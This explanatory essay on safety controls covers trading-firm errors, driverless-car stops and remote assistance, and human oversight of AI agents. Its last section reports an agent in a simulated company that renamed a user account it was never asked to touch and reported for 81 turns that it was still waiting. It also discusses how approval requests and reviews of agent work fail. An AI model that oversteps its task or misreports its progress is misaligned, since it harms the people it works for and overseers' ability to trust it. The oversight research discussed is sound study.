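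Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. If the loss grew evenly, each minute cost about $10 million. A plan that told staff to disconnect the router first and diagnose the fault afterwards could have kept the loss to about $50 million, if they had disconnected it after five minutes.

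A kill switch of the kind RTS 6 describes would not have been enough at Knight, because it cancels only orders that have not yet executed. Knight's orders were executing almost at once, and the router kept generating more. Knight needed a control that stopped the router itself, such as the throttle.

The SEC also concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have averted the loss. This is more convincing than most claims made with hindsight because the check is simple. A person or a program only had to confirm that all eight servers held the same code. But the check would not have caught a fault in the new code itself. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught both problems.

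Adding a checklist item after each accident mostly protects against repeats of past accidents. Knight had responded to an earlier incident this way. In October 2011, one of its desks traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added an item about test data to its disaster recovery checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

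According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The rule does not mention software installation, but the agency treated Knight's lack of procedures for it as a breach of the general duty to manage risk.

### How a $58 million sale at Citigroup became a $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London error began with a human mistake, and several safeguards partly worked. Two British regulators investigated it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main facts.

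On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The entry meant 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks.

The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

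A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The list mixed 65 notices of hard blocks with the soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode them without reading the whole list. A soft warning about the size of the entire basket was at the bottom, and it showed only that the value could not be found because of the missing data. This was a common-cause failure, since missing market data spoiled both the figure the trader checked and the warning most likely to expose the mistake.

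A final pop-up did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader still clicked "OK", so the confusing list cannot be the whole explanation. The trader may have looked at the total without taking it in, much as the airline captain looked at a switch and saw the position he expected.

| Layer | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
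|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | $444 billion |
| Soft warnings | 0 | 0 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | 0 | 0 | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Monitoring staff | 0 | 0 | $24.6 billion |
| Trader's cancellation | 42 | The rest | 0 |

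The published amounts are rounded, so the differences between them are approximate. Before the trader cancelled the orders, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, including some from orders that the system later suspended.

The sale was this small partly because the algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day. In just under 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. The slow pace left time for automatic controls to suspend most of those orders and for the trader to cancel the rest. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in total.

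### Who noticed the Citigroup error

Within about six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched that screen was on leave. It had handed over to another desk six minutes before the trader entered the basket, and a post on the team had been vacant for a year. The covering desk was soon answering clients' questions about the falling market. Its staff phoned around the bank and read news services to find the cause, but did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

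A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk about the remaining eight at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk screen should have shown that the bank had an exposure of about $1.1 billion and would gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing quickly. This check worked where the earlier ones had failed because it used the bank's actual position rather than the order the trader had typed. The timing of the check was also partly luck.

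### What the limits stopped and what they let through

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value but only 17% of the orders. The mistake had multiplied every order by about 7,700. The main hard limit was $2 billion per stock, so it blocked orders in stocks where the trader had meant to sell more than about $260,000 and let most smaller ones through. A second limit, of 200 million shares per order, also stopped some orders.

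Citigroup later cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. This would have stopped more, but not everything, because a large basket can contain hundreds of orders that each look acceptable. Based on the published totals, up to about 220 orders, worth up to $55 billion, could have passed even the lower limit.

A hard limit on the basket's total value would have blocked all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank did not extend it to London until 11 days after the error. The FCA calls this limit the primary preventive control for a mistake of this kind.

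Even the new hard block of $4 billion is high for a trader who wants to sell $58 million. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and only soft warnings would have applied. Hard limits set well above normal business stop absurd orders, but the trader still has to notice large mistakes below the limit.

The event is much weaker evidence about soft warnings in general. It shows that a trader can dismiss hundreds of them and a correct final total, but the notices do not record how often traders cancel a wrong order after a warning. Citigroup could not have known either, since its internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. After another incident that year, a trader on the same desk said that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Train drivers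 learn to cancel a warning horn under similar conditions.

The display made matters worse. The software could put the basket's total first, or ask the trader to type the intended value and compare it with the calculated one. The second design would work only if traders could not copy the calculated figure from the screen. Operators of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine defeated a similar check by copying values in this way.

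### The case against tight limits

If nearly all orders are genuine, most of the orders that a tight limit stops will be genuine too. Stopping an order can also cost money. The PRA describes a case at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The two orders should have cancelled each other out, but an exchange rejected both because they exceeded its €20 million limit.

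Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two, and the first part, for 2 million shares, went through just before the close. The second part and the sale were too late. The lone purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but the order it rejected was intentional. Citigroup's software should have split the orders in advance, and the bank later changed it to do so.

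Citigroup also had a control that suspended an order after a price move. The bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely. At 5%, the control would probably have interrupted many sound trades that month, and staff would have had to release them one by one. On 2 May 2022, it stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA says that a 5% threshold would have stopped more, and criticises the bank for not reviewing the figure in over two years. That criticism is fair, though the original decision may have been sensible. A firm that loosens a limit in an emergency could give the change an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless somebody renews the change.

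How tight a limit should be depends on how quickly the firm can release a genuine order that the limit has blocked. Past orders can help the firm choose the limit. Suppose a desk sent 20,000 genuine baskets last year, none above $900 million and 100 above $200 million. A hard block at $1 billion would have stopped no genuine baskets, and one at $200 million would have stopped about two a week. If a second person can check each of those within minutes, the lower limit is probably worth the trouble. If the limit stopped 50 a day, that person would soon approve them by habit.

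The approval also has to come from somebody other than the trader, because a limit that traders can change themselves does not reliably block them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of automated price quotes without the required approval. They did not know that they needed permission, and only 31 of the changes were increases.

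### Why yearly reviews missed the gaps

Both firms had reviewed their controls before the errors. When the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff and others concluded that the firm complied with it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which mistakenly stated that Knight had "processes" to comply rather than that its controls complied.

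Citigroup's internal auditors judged 79% of the controls they tested on the trader's desk to be effective in 2018, and 61% in a larger audit in 2020. Such percentages help identify weak controls, but they give trivial and vital controls the same weight and leave out controls that don't exist. The desk could therefore have scored 100% while London still had no basket limit.

In August 2020, the PRA asked firms to assess themselves against 11 issues with trading controls. Citigroup reported weaknesses on all 11 and planned 59 improvements. In January 2022, three months before the error, the PRA told Citigroup that its response on preventive controls was still incomplete. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money, and again found weaknesses in some firms' self-assessments and testing records.

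Firms can also remove a safeguard without noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check in its router because another system already performed it. A software bug disabled three other controls at the same time, including the one that blocks duplicate orders. In May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. The disabled control could not raise an alert, so the exchange noticed first. Staff stopped the router after it had generated more than a million orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate.

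The yearly stress test that RTS 6 requires would not necessarily reveal such gaps, because it checks whether the controls cope with twice the firm's highest recent volume of messages and trades, not whether they stop a wrong order. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that periodic testing of the controls is the basis for the chief executive's certificate. The most informative test would send a deliberate error through every system in turn. An outside reviewer found that Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time. On a copy of the live system, a tester could have typed 58 million into the wrong box, dismissed every warning and seen how much of the basket reached the simulated exchange.

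## Safe stops and remote staff in driverless cars

A driverless car that stops automatically still takes up part of the road, so the danger depends on where it stops. Stopping in a parking bay harms nobody, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway endangers the car's passengers, and blocking the entrance to a fire station endangers other people. Engineers call the automatic stop a minimal risk manoeuvre because they do not claim that it removes all the risk.

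### From request to standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the most precise rules for such a stop. It covers systems that drive a car on a motorway at up to 130 km/h while the person in the driver's seat does something else. That person does not have to watch for errors but must take over when the system signals them to.

The system must first check that the driver can take over. It has to detect at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or a touch on the controls, within 30 seconds. If it does not, it gives a warning and, at most 15 seconds later, a formal request to take over. It also makes the request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, if a part fails, or if the car is about to reach roadworks or its exit.

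| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The request starts, and any film on the car's own screen stops | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car starts to brake, with its hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | The car is stationary | About 520 m |

The distances assume that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. This is firm braking, but well short of an emergency stop. When a handover is foreseeable, as at a motorway exit, the system must request it early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody takes over. After a severe failure, the car may start braking immediately.

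The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest "under the given circumstances", which may be the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes by itself, it stops in the lane it is in. A car can therefore comply with the regulation and still stop in fast traffic just beyond a bend. The system then switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car will not move until a driver on board drives it away.

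### When the driver's seat is empty

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so its computer has to deal with faults by itself, within a limited area and range of conditions, and stop safely if it cannot go on. Companies back it up with remote staff. A British working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of UN vehicle documents, distinguishes four things such staff may do: disable the automated driving, observe the fleet, send a car information while its computer goes on driving (remote assistance), or drive the car themselves.

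Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, relies on remote assistance. When the software has low confidence in its reading of a situation, it sends a question to a human agent, who looks at the scene and replies.

Unlike a supervisor in a cockpit or control room, the remote agent is not watching when the trouble starts. Boredom therefore matters less, but the agent never learns of an error that the software does not detect. The agent also has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds, mostly through the car's own cameras.

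Remote assistance is commercially attractive because one agent can serve many cars. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said in 2023 that the company's cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, a hundred cars would occupy three agents on average.

### The rules in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes under two treaties, so the many reports that called the rules adopted were only partly correct.

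The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 treaty. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each member of that treaty decides how much of the text to put into its own law. European countries, Britain and Japan belong to a 1958 treaty, under which members recognise each other's approvals. For them the text is still a draft, numbered Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 members object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would be in force within about a month, but the six-month period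 runs until the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a data recorder and continuous monitoring, and their cars must drive at least as well as a competent person. The rules cover stopping in less detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE International pointed out in April that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a safe condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place, so a car parked across a junction would count as having reached a safe condition.

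British papers from September and October 2026 show that much is still undecided, including what must happen after a car has stopped. One suggests new requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not come.

American federal rules do not specify how a driverless car should stop or how many remote staff a company needs. NHTSA's voluntary guidance was last updated in 2017, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The agency is collecting comments until July 2027 on a new version, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency has also withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating driverless fleets. States issue the operating permits, and California requires driverless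 cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition and to keep a communication link with remote staff.

Britain decides case by case whether a car approved under Regulation 157 legally counts as self-driving, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, a licensed company must be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey if nobody on board can take over. The company therefore answers for the remote team, though the detailed duties depend on later regulations.

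### Tempe, 2018: the brake that waited

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did.

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

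Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. After that second, the software calculated that even full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked as hard as its settings allowed when it detected the danger, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take effect, the impact speed would have been about 25 mph.

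The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own computer was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with slight variations. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 simulations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber was relying on the supervisor in the driver's seat to intervene. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Someone watching the road would probably have had time to brake. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its supervisors ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Some months earlier, the company had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the supervisors, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. The test division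 had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

The one-second wait had some justification, because a test car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag will eventually be hit from behind. But Uber reduced false stops by relying on a person to handle emergencies, without checking whether that person was ready. After the crash, it removed the delay and left Volvo's braking switched on.

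### San Francisco, 2023: the car that moved again

Cruise's robotaxis had no supervisor on board. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

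Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. Cruise had designed its cars to clear the lane after a minor side impact. One camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software did not track them. The car moved off within seconds, before remote staff could look.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision. Cruise had good reason to get its cars out of the way, because San Francisco's transport agency had by then logged nearly 600 incidents with driverless cars, many of them unexpected stops that blocked traffic. But a longer manoeuvre needs more of the system to work. A car can stop with only its brakes, but to pull over it also needs steering, a free space and accurate information about what is around and underneath it. A collision is strong evidence that this information was wrong. In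 November, Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a crash of this kind.

Cruise's plan for dealing with the authorities also failed. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had left the dragging out of what it first showed officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise commissioned, found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and then not mentioned what it showed. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

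A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency number and only later directed the car to the kerb. Blocking a lane for a few minutes was worthwhile because it let a person look before the car moved.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo was running part of its Bay Area fleet of more than 800 cars, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

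The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm before a car crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in "a concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and cars waited at junctions that were already jammed. Videos showed them with their hazard lights on.

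No part of the system failed in the usual sense. Each car behaved as designed when it could not determine how to proceed, and Waymo does not report that its agents gave wrong answers. Waymo had planned for dark junctions and small outages, but not for hundreds of cars in this state at once. It eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day.

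Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It does not say how many got stuck or for how long. If 1% of attempts had ended in a long wait, there would have been about 70 blockages despite a 99% success rate.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that the cars also blocked each other. A remote agent who handles one car's request at a time can tell that car to proceed when the obstacle is another robotaxi waiting for its own response, so someone has to decide which car moves first.

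### How a shared cause swamps a remote team

Suppose a company runs 240 cars, and each sends a question once every two hours on average. That makes two questions a minute. An agent needs 30 seconds for each, so one agent would be busy all the time. The company puts four on duty. By the standard queueing formula, only about 2% of questions have to wait, as long as the cars run into difficulty independently.

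Then the power fails in a third of the area. The 80 cars there now need confirmation after every four minutes of driving, while the other 160 carry on as before. The four agents can answer eight questions a minute, but the fleet would send about 19 a minute if every answer came promptly. A queue builds up. It does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting asks nothing new. It settles when the number of questions matches what the team can handle:

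80 ÷ (4 + *w*) + 160 ÷ (120 + *w*) = 8

Here *w* is the time in minutes from a question to its answer. The solution is just under 8 minutes.

| | Normal day | Blackout, 30 seconds per answer | Blackout, 60 seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the team can give per minute | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Time from question to answer | About half a minute | About 8 minutes | About 24 minutes |
| Cars standing still in the dark area | Rarely more than one or two | 53 of 80 | 68 of 80 |

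The last column allows for gridlock, which makes each scene harder to judge. When answers take twice as long, the waits triple. The blackout also stops cars on streets where the lights are working, because they share the queue and wait as long as cars in the dark area.

Fifty-three stopped robotaxis also do more than 53 times the harm of one. Other drivers can go around a single stopped car, but that many may block the detours as well, including those an ambulance would take.

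To keep up, the company would need at least ten agents, plus a few spare. It could call in reserves, but they might take half an hour to log on. It could give priority to cars that block a junction. Or it could let a car that knows about the outage cross without asking, as Waymo chose to do. This reduces the number of questions and works for a fleet of any size. But it also removes the agent's check, which is acceptable only if the software handles dark junctions well without it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it does, though Waymo has not published how many of them needed an agent's answer.

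### The school bus in Austin

A shorter queue would not help if the answer were wrong. In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Officials in Austin had counted at least 19 times since the start of the school year when Waymo's cars illegally passed one, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

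On 12 January 2026 it happened again, but this time the software did the right thing first. The account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, but it confirms the remote worker's part. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. (The Star's report links this exchange to a different incident two days later, but the NTSB's own page places it on 12 January.)

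The car had correctly stopped and was in a safe state until the remote agent's answer released it. In most of the earlier failures of supervision, somebody did too little, but this agent answered, as the job required. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The agent may have had a poor view, drawn the wrong conclusion from seeing other cars go past, or been in a hurry.

Under this design, a wrong "No" from the agent could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait a little longer. Waymo could treat the two answers differently, for instance by asking a second agent before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or by keeping the car stopped while its own cameras still detect a stop arm. That would take more staff time, but only for a rare kind of question.

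### What changed afterwards

After the blackout, Waymo promised better emergency plans and more training for police and fire crews, in addition to the software update. The school-bus problem has lasted longer. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in the safety of automated driving, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began.

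Both he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to prove that they can handle a large-scale failure. Cummings also wants federal rules for remote operations, with a backup team for catastrophes. The Cyprus Mail, which carried their comments, also reported that California's vehicle department was drafting standards for remote drivers. Under a separate California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must instruct the fleet within two minutes. That would help at a fire, but cars already stuck in a blackout may be unable to leave.

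Federal action has mostly consisted of requests and plans. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator wrote to developers urging them to improve how their cars respond to police and emergencies (Automotive Service Association, *NHTSA Urges Automated Driving System Developers to Improve Law Enforcement Interactions*, 2026). The agency planned to meet them by the end of the month, and its agenda includes a rule on performance assessments, which is at the earliest stage (Venable, *The On-Ramp*, 2026). A Senate investigation has raised concerns about remote assistance staff, according to School Bus Fleet. The Transportation Secretary wants mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, along with fewer limits on deployment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

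Driverless fleets are growing faster than the rules that govern them. Waymo was in 15 American cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). NHTSA has allowed Amazon's Zoox to run 2,500 vehicles of its own design for two years under closer oversight.

### Whether a car in doubt should stop

The argument for stopping by default is strong. A slow or stationary car does much less damage than a moving one, and software that cannot interpret a scene cannot reliably determine whether it is safe to continue. Nobody can list every odd situation in advance, but a car can stop in almost all of them. The Tempe crash shows what can happen when designers suppress braking to avoid false stops. Most unnecessary stops on a city street delay other people by a minute or two.

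Critics can accept all of this and still object to stopping by default, because stops are not always harmless or unrelated to each other. Stopping on a fast road is dangerous, and a blackout can make many cars stop at once. Koopman worries that after an earthquake, many cars would stop just as fire engines needed the streets. Passengers may also be safer if the car keeps moving, for example when water is rising around it.

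Much of this disagreement disappears if the default depends on the danger. A car about to hit something should brake at once. After a collision, it should stay where it is until a person has checked the situation. If the software can't determine what to do but the path is clear, creeping forward to a place where the car blocks nobody is often better than waiting in the junction for an answer. This is hard to put into practice because the same unreliable software must also identify which case applies.

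Little is known about how often the default does harm. The federal reporting scheme, which NHTSA (2026) is renewing in a reduced form, concentrates on crashes, so it may never record a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for three minutes without hitting anything. Regulators could ask companies to report every stop in a traffic lane that lasts more than, say, two minutes, including the location, the cause and how long an agent took to respond.

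The companies could measure the rest themselves. They could run a seeded-error test by adding recorded scenes with known answers, including some with school buses, to the agents' ordinary queue and counting the wrong replies. To check whether the team is large enough, they could simulate an evening blackout across the whole fleet and send all the resulting questions to the agents on duty.

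## Stop rules and approval steps for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, for example by reading files, running commands and sending messages. The term does not include the human remote agents who answer queries from robotaxis. An AI agent's supervisor is usually the person who gave it the task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. Instead it renamed a user account, sent its question to the wrong person, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. By the end of the run, it had not copied anything or restored the account's name.

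An approval step would have made the agent ask a person before it changed the account. An automatic check could have blocked the change, or stopped the run after, say, ten turns without progress. A third safeguard is a company plan that sets out when the developer must halt the use or training of a model altogether.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Restoring its memory to an earlier point would not, for example, reverse the renaming of an account. Restarting the agent can make things worse, because it may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation message repeated the action in 53% of trials.

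Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose grading approval by risk. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions need independent verification. This design has not been tested. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a reviewer is no real control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the action has taken effect.

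### How approvals pile up

The number of requests a supervisor receives is

agents × steps per agent per hour × share of steps that need approval.

Suppose an agent takes 120 steps an hour and one step in ten needs approval. If the supervisor spends a minute on each request, one agent takes up 12 minutes of every hour and five agents take up the whole hour. With ten agents, the supervisor has 30 seconds per request and no time for other work. Questions from robotaxis pile up, but a supervisor of AI agents can clear any queue in seconds by approving all the requests without reading them.

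When an agent asks for approval less often, errors can accumulate over a long run. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of an error-free run falls below half at 69 steps. Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, and one mistake often leads to others, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Software developers seem to oversee AI agents mostly by checking their work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers did little monitoring while their agents worked, and that reviewing the result was the most visible form of oversight. They also set limits before instructing the agent, and some planned the work with it.

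### Two figures and where they come from

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues cite two findings from earlier papers on how much agents depend on people. They report that 74% of 86 systems in use rely primarily on human evaluation, and that two systems of almost equal accuracy needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. Both findings are narrower than they appear.

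The 74% figure for human evaluation comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people building agents conducted between July and October 2025. Of 306 respondents, 86 had a system in production or on trial, but only 31 of those answered the question about evaluation, and about 23 ticked human evaluation. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, because many came through the researchers' own events and networks.

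Respondents could also tick several methods, and 52% ticked evaluation by another AI model, so the answers show that people are involved, not that they do most of the checking. Some of that checking happens during development, when experts mark test answers, so the 74% is not the share of agents that ask before they act. A different question comes closer to measuring that. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent runs for about ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that teams chose these short runs because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough.

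The other pair of figures comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. They had 16 agent systems audit 750 hospital cases, answering questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight policy determines which verdicts go to a clinician.

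| System | Correct without review | Cases a person must review to reach 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

In every 1,000 cases, a hospital that chose GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than one that chose Sonnet 5. The likely reason is that Sonnet 5's wrong verdicts are easier to identify in advance, for instance because its stated confidence in them is lower. An organisation that compares agents only by accuracy would miss this difference.

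The shares of cases to review are harder to interpret. To raise accuracy from 72.8% to 76%, reviewers have to correct about an eighth of GPT-5.4's errors. Perfect reviewers could do that by checking 12% of the cases at random. The method requires 39.2%, which suggests that it assumes fallible reviewers, adds a wide margin for chance, or counts more than the verdict. At 76%, the agent and its reviewers together still get almost one audit in four wrong.

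### What people catch when they review an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a seeded-error test with 36 people who supervised a programming agent. Each person completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

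Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager who asks supervisors whether they are sure will learn very little. Time spent was a better guide. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they did not, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. People who rated themselves advanced programmers did better than beginners, but regular users of AI agents did no better than others.

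A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When the hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Catch rates rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions turned out. Practice could explain part of that rise, but telling supervisors which planted errors they missed is easy to try.

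Approving single actions appears to be even harder. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Like the 3% override rate in the invented benefits office, this figure does not show how carefully people check, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

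The company also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched off either all requests or those for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before it starts. Plans are submitted less often than other requests and take some reading. People may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

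Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

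Safety engineers usually assume that a person will respond correctly to an alarm nine times in ten. An approval request is a much weaker signal, because it looks the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database was at stake would probably read more carefully, but the experiment did not measure how much more.

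### What an automatic check catches and misses

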